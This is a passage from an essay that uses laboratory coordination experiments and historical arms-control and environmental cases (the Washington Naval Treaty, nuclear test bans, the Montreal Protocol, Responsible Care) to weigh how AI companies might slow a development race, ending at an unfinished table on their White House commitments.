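All five sessions in the first row eventually fell to an effort of 1. In the second row, where groups grew slowly, three sessions kept an effort of 7 from two players to 12, which no group of that size had managed before, though one of them later fell to 4. If each session counts as one observation, the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance (a one-sided p-value of about 0.1).

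The third row suggests that newcomers need to see a record of restraint. If two AI companies kept to a slower schedule, the third would have to be able to check that they had. But a visible history can also do harm. In one session, the lowest effort fell by one each time someone joined. Several players came to expect this and lowered their own effort in advance.

In a companion experiment, four players acted as managers and decided when to add people to their groups. All four added people too quickly at first, and effort fell. Two started over, grew their groups more slowly and reached 12 players with lowest efforts of 6 and 7. This suggests that waiting until a group is steady before adding anyone may work better than following a fixed timetable.

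*Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports an experiment in which players in a weak-link game could leave groups or merge them. Larger groups were more productive, so players had a reason to expand. Most communities began with small groups whose members put in high effort and trusted each other enough to tolerate an occasional bad round, and ended up with large groups that coordinated well. Players who had doubts at first eventually joined.

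Weber's experiment least resembles a technology race in its treatment of players who haven't yet joined. They received a fixed payment while they waited and could not affect the founders. A company that stays outside a slowdown keeps racing, so the founders may lose customers or their lead long before the last member joins. Weber's result fits a race best when the outsiders are too far behind to exploit the slowdown.

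### A reward for groups that have already failed

Weber acknowledged that his experiment didn't show how a large group already stuck could recover. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied this problem with a weak-link game in which the four employees of an imaginary firm received a bonus that depended on the lowest effort among them. The bonus started low, and the employees typically ended up at the worst outcome. The experimenters then raised the bonus by different amounts.

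One would expect a larger increase in the bonus to persuade many more people to put in the effort. Suppose an hour of effort costs each of four employees $5 and earns each a bonus of $6 if all four put it in. The effort is worthwhile only for an employee who is at least 83 per cent sure that the other three will all do the same. A bonus of $8 lowers this threshold to 63 per cent, and a bonus of $14 lowers it to 36 per cent.

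Large bonus increases worked no better than small ones. Almost all employees raised their effort when the bonus went up, whatever the amount. Brandts and Cooper concluded that the increase served mainly as a signal that it was time to change. If enough employees raised their effort a lot, the others generally followed, including some who hadn't reacted at first. Players could see each other's individual efforts, which probably helped, because one slow colleague couldn't hide the effort of those who moved early.

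The gains mostly lasted after the experimenters cut the bonus, as one would expect in an assurance game. A temporary subsidy for slower AI development could in principle have the same lasting effect, but only if the companies were also in an assurance game.

Restarting the game without changing the bonus gave the firms a signal, but they did not recover. In the experiment with voluntary mergers, a restart did speed up success, perhaps because some groups there had already learned to cooperate. A long history of failure weakened the effect of raising the bonus but did not remove it. For a race, this suggests that a new announcement or summit may achieve little unless it comes with at least a modest change in what companies gain by slowing down.

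### Leaving a harmful norm

A group can remain stuck even if nobody in it is lazy or greedy. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied small societies whose members gradually came to prefer a new behaviour while the old one was still the norm. Players met in pairs and paid a penalty if their choices differed, with a larger penalty for the less common choice. Each player wanted to change if enough others did, so this was a coordination problem similar to an assurance game.

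A threshold model correctly predicted social tipping and norm change in 96 per cent of the laboratory societies. This is good evidence that such models describe real behaviour when the incentives are known. The result doesn't make tipping in an industry predictable, because the experimenters set the incentives themselves, whereas nobody knows the thresholds of AI companies.

In some versions, the players chose the size of the penalty for nonconformity. They set it too high, which kept in place a norm that was bad for them. Andreoni and colleagues also found that people often held back to avoid the cost of the transition, and that policies that gave a society a common understanding of the benefits helped it to change. Those who started the change tended to tolerate risk more and dislike conformity more than others did.

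Other experiments have found that a minority of about 25 to 35 per cent can establish a new norm. These minorities succeeded in games where each player who switched made the new choice more attractive to the rest. In a weak-link game, two out of three players get nothing extra for their restraint if the third refuses. So although one of three leading AI developers would be a minority of that size, the finding may not apply to them if their race is a weak-link game.

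### Small steps when cheating pays

Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma give less support to starting small. In a 2006 study, James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson had people play it twice, splitting a fixed total stake between the rounds in different ways. In both theory and practice, the best split put the smaller amount first. But cooperation was low in the round with the high stake. Cooperation over a small amount doesn't fully show whether a player is trustworthy or waiting for a better opportunity to cheat.

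In *How to subsidize contributions to public goods*, Offerman and van der Veen (2015) found that a sudden subsidy increase can raise contributions more than a gradual one. In a public goods game, players can keep their money or contribute to something that benefits everyone. Contributing is best for the group, but each player usually earns more by keeping the money, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters raised a subsidy for contributions either quickly or very slowly. An intermediate subsidy had a modest effect on contributions either way. When the subsidy reached a substantial level, the effect was strong if the increase had been quick but still modest if it had been gradual.

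The players' task grew in the Beijing experiment, whereas the cost of contributing fell in this one, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Raising a demand slowly gives people time to gain confidence, but they may never have a clear moment to change together if a reward grows slowly. A government might therefore do best to introduce a large incentive at once and phase in the accompanying duties, though none of these experiments tested that combination.

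The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that even hostile states could begin with small steps. In his plan, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), one side announces a small concession, carries it out and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other side does, the next concession can be larger. The first side keeps the ability to retaliate throughout, so its rival can't gain much from a betrayal. The best-known possible case is the exchange of gestures between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1963.

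The earlier prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B shows why this might work. If the game is split into ten rounds, each with a tenth of the original payoffs, two racing companies get 0.1 each per round. A slows down in the first two rounds, since it can't know before the second whether B will respond. If B keeps racing, A has lost 0.2 and goes back to racing. If B slows down from the second round onwards, A loses 0.1 in the first round but gains 0.2 in each of the other nine, for a net gain of 1.7. The attempt is worthwhile if A thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that B will respond this way. As in any repeated prisoner's dilemma, the plan still depends on there being no known last round.

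Researchers have mostly tested GRIT in parts, often with a prisoner's dilemma and a programmed opponent. In one experiment, the program first answered players' penalties with penalties of its own, then sent honest promises to cooperate. Players who had received a penalty equal to their own cooperated more at first than those who had received a penalty of 20 points or 5 points. The effect soon faded, presumably because the program never retaliated when players exploited its promises. This fits Osgood's insistence on keeping the means to retaliate. However, an opponent that had not retaliated at all in the first part of the experiment did about as well as one that had retaliated equally.

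Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory research in 1978 and found support for the main steps in the GRIT plan. The tests suggest that people respond to clear and honest concessions. But a programmed opponent has no temptation to cheat and doesn't have to persuade an angry parliament or board of directors to approve the next concession. The experiments therefore show more about how people respond to a GRIT strategy than about whether real rivals could keep one up.

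In Joel Watson's 1999 and 2002 models of starting small, partners can leave whenever they like, and cooperation that begins small and grows is an equilibrium. A player who leaves a bad partner early loses little. If the partners can't reverse their steps, for example because each has destroyed equipment that it can't replace, they can punish each other only by making no further concessions, so there must always be some still to come. In models with irreversible steps, restraint keeps rising but never quite reaches its limit. If the payoffs change smoothly, that limit is below full cooperation however patient the players are.

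### Choosing a game that is easier to win

People in a prisoner's dilemma could agree to play a different game instead of trying to cooperate in that one. In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2017) let groups of five vote on whether to switch. In both games, each player decided whether to contribute to a public good. Everyone benefited from the contributions in the prisoner's dilemma, including players who gave nothing, but only contributors benefited in the tipping game.

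The tipping game had two versions. In the theory's simplest form, both cost the same to join, but one charged contributors an extra 2, so its best outcome was worth 8 to each player instead of 10. The table lists a player's payoff for contributing, followed by the payoff for refusing.

| Others who contribute | Prisoner's dilemma | Tipping game worth 10 | Tipping game worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or 5 | 2 or 5 | 0 or 5 |
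| 1 | 4 or 7 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 5 |
| 2 | 6 or 9 | 6 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 8 or 11 | 8 or 5 | 6 or 5 |
| 4 | 10 or 13 | 10 or 5 | 8 or 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns 3 more by refusing to contribute, while in the tipping games a player earns more by contributing once two or three others do. Each group voted four times and played five rounds after each vote. Everyone could see the others' votes and contributions.

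Every group that chose a tipping game reached full contributions. All the groups soon moved to the tipping game when it was worth 10, but only half did when it was worth 8. The others stayed with the prisoner's dilemma, apparently because they could earn 10 in it, although they ended up earning less than the groups that switched.

A group needs three of its five members to contribute in every round to average 8 in the prisoner's dilemma. The groups that stayed in that game had cooperated more in it than the others, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that this partial success made them less likely to leave. Since the groups chose for themselves whether to switch, those that did may have been better at coordinating anyway. But they changed their behaviour immediately after switching, which suggests that the new game made a difference.

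The public vote also helped. In the tipping game worth 10, three supporters are enough to make contributing worthwhile for each of them. In the game worth 8, three aren't quite enough, but a fourth player who expects them to contribute gains by joining. The supporters can anticipate this. A vote can therefore start a change that would be risky for any one player to start alone.

For AI, the ordinary game resembles a general promise to limit risky research, which benefits even a company that breaks it. A tipping version might be a technical safety standard that becomes more valuable as more customers and suppliers adopt it. Even a clumsy standard of this kind could reduce danger more than an ideal limit that companies ignore. It's harder to see how a standard could make a complete pause attractive to each company.

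Barrett and Dannenberg describe two experiments in which players could vote to add a fine to a two-person prisoner's dilemma. In the first, the fine applied only to a player who cheated a cooperative partner, which made mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Only about half the groups voted for it, although those that did earned more. The fine had a larger effect when players chose it than when the experimenters imposed it. In the second, the fine lowered the payoff from every outcome but made cooperation the better choice whatever the partner did. Only about half the players supported it at first, but when they could vote before each of five rounds, only two of 20 groups were still playing the original game by the end.

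Threatening to restrict trade is a less reliable way to change the game. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) examined agreements that link trade to the supply of a public good, as in Costanza's proposal for a boycott of the nuclear powers. They showed that this link can at best produce a coordination game, in which players may still settle on the bad equilibrium. In their experiment, the link sometimes helped and sometimes did harm, depending on how much there was to gain from trade.

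Setting a common target is a milder change. In *Steady steps versus sudden shifts*, Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf (2021) ran two experiments on avoiding a shared loss and found that people defected less when the group had to reach a target than when every small contribution helped equally. A target makes the problem more like an assurance game, because one more contribution can make a large difference when the group is close to the target. A safety limit beyond which a disaster becomes possible might have the same effect, but only if companies agreed on where it was.

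### From student players to companies

The players in Beijing earned about $3 each for the whole experiment, and Weber's players could earn at most 90 cents in a round. People may be more cautious when a company or country is at stake, which could lead them to cooperate if they fear a disaster, or to race if they fear losing to a rival. The experiments can't show which fear would be stronger.

Whether losses carry over from one round to the next may matter more than their size. A player in Beijing who lost 14 points began the next round with a new 20, level with everyone else. A developer that slows down while its rival races begins the next round behind, and after a few such rounds it may have no influence on the outcome. Real competitors therefore have fewer chances to experiment, and a failed attempt at cooperation harms them more.

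Students who meet as strangers also lack the history that companies have with each other. That history may make agreement easier if the executives have worked together, or harder if they have spent years suing each other. And a student decides alone, whereas a board can overrule a chief executive who wants to slow down, and staff can leave for a competitor.

The players in all the games described here knew how their own and other people's choices would affect their earnings. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know this, but AI developers do not. Even with this knowledge, half of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups kept choosing the worse game when the better one was worth 8.

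## How earlier races and shared dangers were brought under control

Governments and companies have sometimes faced choices like those in these experiments, but with fleets, weapons and profits at stake. In 1922, five governments agreed to scrap battleships. In 1963, three nuclear powers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, after an earlier halt had failed. Governments later phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and American chemical companies promised each other that they would pollute less. The table compares these cases, with separate rows for the two halts to nuclear testing.

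| Case | Who moved first | How many moved at once | What others could check | Penalty | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | United States | Five states | Notices of new ships | Rivals could build again | Until the end of 1936 |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Soviet Union | Three states | Large tests, from a distance | Rivals could test again | Nearly three years |
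| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States | Three states, then others | All banned tests, from a distance | Rivals could test again | In force since 1963 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | States with early national limits | At least 11 states | Each state's yearly data | Trade bans on outsiders | In force since 1989 |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | A trade association | About 130 companies | Companies' reports on themselves | Expulsion, never used | No faster progress by 1996 |

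### Five navies and one date

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build many more battleships and battle cruisers, the "capital ships" by which governments then judged a navy. The American government invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a conference in Washington in November 1921. The treaty the five countries signed would eventually limit their capital ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It is printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in the Foreign Relations of the United States series.

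The Washington Naval Treaty was a large step that all five signatories took together. It took effect only when all of them had ratified it, in August 1923. The three largest navies then had six months to make their surplus ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start building a new capital ship until November 1931. According to the U.S. Navy, the limits were below the size of the existing fleets, so most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships.

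Fixed ratios suit a race because a navy's strength matters mainly in comparison with its rivals'. If a navy with 50 ships and one with 30 both scrap half, they keep 25 and 15, and neither has gained on the other. But the countries first have to agree on the ratio. Japan's naval leaders thought they needed 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. The difference was 52,500 tons at the treaty's limits, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

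Japan's leaders gave way at the Washington Naval Conference because they expected to lose a naval race with the United States. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) recounts that they told their delegate, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, that Japan could not compete with the United States in numbers and that a failed conference would start more intense competition. Katō also saw an advantage in the deal because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, which made it less of a threat to Japan (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*).

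Costlow, an analyst who is sceptical of arms control, argues that the treaty only ratified decisions that governments had already made. Since 1919, Britain had budgeted on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years, the US Congress wanted to save money, and Katō had no hope of paying for the fleet he had designed. This explains why all three governments wanted to stop, but it doesn't show that any of them would have scrapped finished ships while the others kept theirs. Their position fits an assurance game, where a joint move should work best.

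The treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel and how large the ship would be. It could lay the new keel 17 years after completing the old ship and replace the old ship after 20 years, which left about three years for construction. A rival that noticed an illegal keel would therefore have had a long time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the lag before detection was short compared with the time it took to gain an advantage.

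The treaty also set no fine for cheating. If any government gave notice that it was leaving, the treaty would end for all five two years later, but not before the end of 1936. The penalty for leaving was that the other four could build again. This is the same arrangement as the conditional plan of companies A and B, and it deters only a government that still expects to lose the race.

### The ships that nobody had limited

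The powers kept competing in other kinds of ship. They could build vessels of up to 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* confirms that they could build any number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan soon led the world in heavy cruisers, which its navy intended as substitutes for battleships. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, quoted by Costlow, judged that the conference "ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament" of heavy cruisers.

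The United States, Britain and Japan signed a second treaty in London in 1930, which closed part of the gap left by the first by limiting their smaller warships. They also agreed not to start building replacement capital ships before 1937 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). So a reform that began with one large joint step continued with smaller ones. Limits on AI could leave a similar gap. If developers agreed to cap the size of their training runs, for example, they might put the money into better algorithms or into running existing models for longer.

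Japan gave notice in December 1934, and *Time* reported that both treaties would end on 31 December 1936. The remaining powers negotiated a replacement in 1936, but the American delegate Norman Davis regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed it and that it did not reduce total tonnage (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936).

The rivals still did not trust each other after thirteen years of compliance. Many Japanese officers resented the unequal ratio from the day their government accepted it, and Japan's official policy came to treat war with the United States as inevitable. Costlow also blames the treaty for leading the United States to restrain itself more than the treaty required. Congress didn't build up to the limits, partly because it expected further agreements to make new ships a waste of money. Japan didn't reciprocate, and its planners saw an opportunity to strike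 before the Americans caught up. If Costlow is right, voluntary restraint beyond the joint limit did harm.

The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy*, a favourable book review, objects that preventing the Second World War is a lot to ask of an agreement about ship tonnages. This seems fair if the treaty is judged by its own aim, which was to stop a race in capital ships. But it gives little encouragement to anyone who hopes that a limited agreement will gradually produce a wider peace.

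### Two attempts to stop nuclear tests

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a ban. Testing halted seven months later, after many hurried tests, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of successes and failures in arms control. A promise to stop at a future date gives everyone a reason to hurry beforehand. A pause in AI development that companies announced months in advance could have the same effect.

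The three governments then refrained from testing for nearly three years without a treaty. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the Americans followed within weeks. The Soviets set off dozens of explosions in about two months, a series that must have taken some time to prepare. A government could get ready to break the halt while still obeying it, as in Gan's model of a pause between two countries.

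The second attempt also began with one side. In a speech at American University in June 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Waging Nonviolence (2013), a publication on peace movements, calls this a unilateral moratorium. It was also conditional, since another country's atmospheric test would have released the United States from it. But it applied at once, leaving no time for a last round of tests. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that talks on a comprehensive ban would take place in Moscow in July, as Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that week.

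Kennedy presented the treaty on 26 July. According to The Daily Item (2013), a local newspaper, it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but not underground, and the parties could monitor one another's compliance without on-site inspection. It took effect in October.

Matching reductions followed in defence budgets, in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and in troops at the front in Central Europe, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Russia Matters, a website on relations with Russia, adds that the two sides neither negotiated these steps in detail nor verified them, but did consult informally before announcing each one. Consulting gives a government a good idea of the reply, so it takes a smaller risk than a government that moves first and waits, as in Osgood's GRIT plan.

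The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment" and considered it a success for this kind of plan. In his account, small gestures that did little to weaken either side militarily changed the political mood, which made larger agreements possible. He thought the process stalled in the autumn of 1963 because it had worked too fast. Expectations were too high, allies such as West Germany were objecting, and an American election year was approaching. The Belfer Center replies that Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson.

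There are good reasons to doubt that the gestures caused the treaty. An essay in The New York Review of Books gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both governments, and to Khrushchev's need to relieve the Soviet economy of the cost of the arms race. According to a paper from the Hoover Institution, Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to seek a comprehensive test ban, and Eisenhower had wanted one since 1958. The American policy therefore began before the speech.

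The negotiators also narrowed their goal. For years the two sides had disagreed about inspections to check for secret underground tests. In June, Kennedy was still asking for a comprehensive ban, but by late July he had settled for one that excluded underground tests and so needed no inspections. This change would have made a treaty easier to reach whatever the mood between the two sides. It would also explain why the treaty lasted longer than the moratorium, since each government could tell whether its rivals were complying with it.

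The drawback of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was that the race continued underground, where the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than it had previously carried out in all environments combined. France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere. The superpowers could tolerate this because neither country was close to overtaking them, which might not be true of a third AI developer.

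### A treaty that waited for enough members

By the mid-1980s, several governments had already limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. A country that acted alone paid for the change but got only part of the benefit, since all countries share the atmosphere.

The first commitments under the Montreal Protocol were modest. The original text, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required the parties to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then reduce it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. They could cancel the last cut by a two-thirds vote. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years.

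The Montreal Protocol did not take effect until enough governments had joined. According to the copy on Qanoon.om, an online collection of Omani law, at least 11 states or regional organisations had to ratify it, and together they had to represent at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. Governments could therefore ratify one at a time, each after its own debate, and none had to act before the others. The protocol opened for signature in September 1987, Britain ratified on 16 December 1988, and the treaty took effect for everyone who had joined on 1 January 1989.

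A rule of this kind is a participation threshold. It works like a conditional commitment because many small decisions made months apart take effect on the same day. Counting consumption as well as states was important because eleven small countries could otherwise have brought the treaty into force while the large consumers stayed out.

A participation threshold protects the first to join a treaty, but it doesn't stop anyone from leaving later. The parties used trade restrictions to discourage that. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, they had to ban imports of the controlled substances from states outside it, and they could later ban imports of products containing them. They also discouraged exports to outsiders by changing how consumption was counted. Consumption was defined as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 exports to outsiders were no longer subtracted. A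 country that made 100 tons, imported 10 and exported 30 would have consumed 80 under the original rule, but if 20 of the exported tons went to outsiders, its consumption now counted as 100. The parties could exempt an outsider from the restrictions if they found that it was meeting the treaty's limits and reporting its data.

The economist Scott Barrett has modelled why such a ban can work. Lecture notes from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give a simple version, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose there are 11 countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Under a trade ban, every country also loses 1 for each country on the other side of the ban.

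| Members | Each member, free trade | Each outsider, free trade | Each member, trade ban | Each outsider, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | −13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −7 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 7 | – | 7 | – |

With free trade, the decision to join the treaty is a prisoner's dilemma. A country outside a treaty with seven members gets a payoff of 7, but would get only 4 if it joined. If members ban trade with non-members, the same country gets 0 outside and 1 inside, so it joins, which gives each remaining country a stronger reason to follow. But the ban makes a small treaty much worse for its members. If there were only four, each would get −7, because they would have cut themselves off from most of the world.

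Negotiators choose the participation threshold, but the tipping point, eight members in this example, depends on what countries stand to gain and lose. If the treaty took effect with four members, they would want to leave. If it required all 11, any one country could block it. A participation threshold of eight avoids both problems, and no country loses anything while it waits for the eighth to ratify. Real negotiators don't know where the tipping point is, so a threshold as high as two-thirds of consumption is a cautious guess.

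The threat also has to be believable. Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. A government can refuse imports of a few chemicals much more easily than imports of everything made with fossil fuels.

### How the limits tightened

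The parties met regularly and had to review the science at least every four years. They could then tighten the limits on listed substances by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of those substances. These adjustments bound every party after six months, including those that had voted against them. Amendments that added new duties bound only the states that ratified them. According to a United Nations handbook, an amendment agreed in London took effect in August 1992, and adjustments agreed in Copenhagen became binding on all parties in September 1993.

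By then the parties had replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs, which developed countries were to finish by 1996. The International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists five amendments. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *Lessons for Climate Action*, membership grew during the following decade and became universal in 2009.

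This sequence resembles the gradual version of the Beijing experiment, except that the ozone parties knew their first duties might become harder. They joined anyway, perhaps partly because they could vote on each increase.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol report their own production and trade every year, and the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes these reports as the means of checking compliance. One country's exports are another's imports, so false figures can show up as a mismatch between the two countries' reports. But smuggling and secret production don't appear in either country's figures.

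### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

A common objection is that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because replacing CFCs turned out to be cheap. In the example, if the cost of cutting emissions falls from 4 to 2, the tipping point drops from eight members to seven. If the cost falls below 1, every country gains by cutting alone, and the treaty is unnecessary. So the objection could mean that cheap substitutes made the treaty easier to agree on, or that they would have solved the problem without a treaty.

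The first version is probably true, but the second has less support. DeSombre, a political scientist, stresses that negotiations began when nobody was sure how much harm the chemicals did or how much it would cost to give them up. The last cut in the 1987 schedule was also 11 years away and could be cancelled, which suggests that the negotiators didn't expect cheap replacements for every use.

The timing makes it hard to tell whether the treaty caused the move away from CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, before the treaty took effect, which supports the view that industry was already moving. But governments had agreed six months earlier to halve consumption, so a company that developed a substitute could expect to find buyers. The treaty may therefore have helped to create the substitutes that made it cheap to comply with. A panel of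 scientists had also just reported new evidence of ozone loss, and no one can separate these causes by looking at a single treaty.

From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs, which gave them a reason to join besides avoiding trade bans. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) cites the protocol and its 2016 amendment on other gases as proof that quick and effective action is possible. How well this approach would work for AI depends largely on whether a safer system can do the same job. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a company that gives up a more capable model may have nothing equivalent to sell.

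### Chemical companies without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was closer to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. In October 1989, the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the programme, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Nash, a researcher on environmental codes, observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that people consider unsafe or unable to control themselves.

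Every member of the association had to take part, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules limited the penalties that competitors could impose on each other.

Companies also had different reasons to join. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme made members cleaner. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared every plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. They counted a plant as improving if its emissions fell relative to the level predicted for a plant of its kind.

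Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large firms and firms with well-known names. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a tenth of the usual variation in yearly improvement between firms, but unlikely to be due to chance.

| Change in yearly improvement after 1989 | Non-members | Members |
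|---|---|---|
| Firms | 11 percentage points faster | 2 percentage points faster |
| Individual plants | 13 percentage points faster | 6 percentage points faster |

These figures come from a second comparison, in which King and Lenox used total emissions to test whether the industry's progress sped up. It did, and emissions weighted by toxicity fell by nearly half over the whole period. But most of the acceleration happened in firms that had not joined the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to these firms, which would mean it succeeded in an unintended way.

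The researchers were cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse. When they controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, though this test could detect an effect only in firms that had joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, or have had fewer easy improvements left. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members reduce emissions faster than other firms.

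The promise may have worked better against accidents. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that plants in the programme had fewer of them. An accident is hard to hide and can ruin the whole industry's reputation, while a slow reduction in routine emissions brings a company little credit. King and Lenox point out that the companies had joined to protect their shared reputation, which a company can sometimes do by improving its image instead of its conduct.

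Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, described how they arise. Bad performers join for protection, members do less than they promised, and outsiders benefit from the good reputation without contributing to it. After Lenox presented follow-up research, the industry replied in The Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had adopted a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes use outside pressure to discipline members and often have third parties check them.

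King and Lenox drew a contrast with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run to police their safety. The institute had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its findings on a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also had fewer members, and regulation reduced competition among them. Any of these differences could explain why it did better.

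### What the cases have in common

In each of the treaties that lasted, governments limited something their rivals could observe without much trust. A battleship takes years to build, a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces far away, and chemicals pass through ports. By contrast, chemical companies promised good management, which outsiders could hardly see. AI looks harder to limit than weapons or chemicals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. They still favour both unilateral and cooperative steps by the United States.

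One actor or a few usually went first, but restraint lasted only once the main competitors were bound from a common date. Their first joint step could be small. The naval powers scrapped ships at once, while the ozone parties began with a freeze. With two or three main rivals, the fear of renewed competition was enough to maintain restraint for a time without outside penalties. That fear was not enough for more than a hundred chemical companies, because one firm's failure to comply would not have made the others give up.

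These patterns rest on very few cases. The table at the start has five rows and five columns of features, so many explanations would fit it equally well. The Montreal Protocol's success could be due to its participation threshold, its trade bans, its small first steps, its fund or its cheap substitutes, and no other row has all but one of these features for comparison. Each treaty also came at a favourable moment, with governments short of money in 1921 and frightened in 1963.

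The cases are also well known partly because they produced results. CNA's study includes one offer that failed, Eisenhower's July 1955 proposal that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The Soviet Union rejected it within two weeks. Britain and Germany held several rounds of talks before 1914 but reached no general agreement to limit their battleships. A fairer comparison would cover every proposal to limit a race, including the many forgotten ones, and check how often each kind worked.

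## What AI companies promised and what they kept

AI companies began making joint safety promises in 2023. As with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, no outside body could punish them for breaking one. Each promise was a step some companies took before anyone had agreed on a wider reform. Some steps required much more sacrifice than others, since a developer gives up very little by publishing a document but could lose the race by stopping work on a model.

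| Promise | First made | Companies | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7, later 16 | Test models, protect them from theft and report on them |
| Companies' own frameworks | September 2023 | 1, later 12 | Add safeguards as models become more dangerous |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Publish such a framework by early 2025 |

### Eight promises to the White House

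In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

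The commitments covered only future models more powerful than existing ones, and the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. None of the eight commitments required a company to delay a model, so the companies' record of keeping them shows little about whether they would slow down.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for public evidence on each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team discussed the 117 of 480 scores on which they disagreed. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.

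| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
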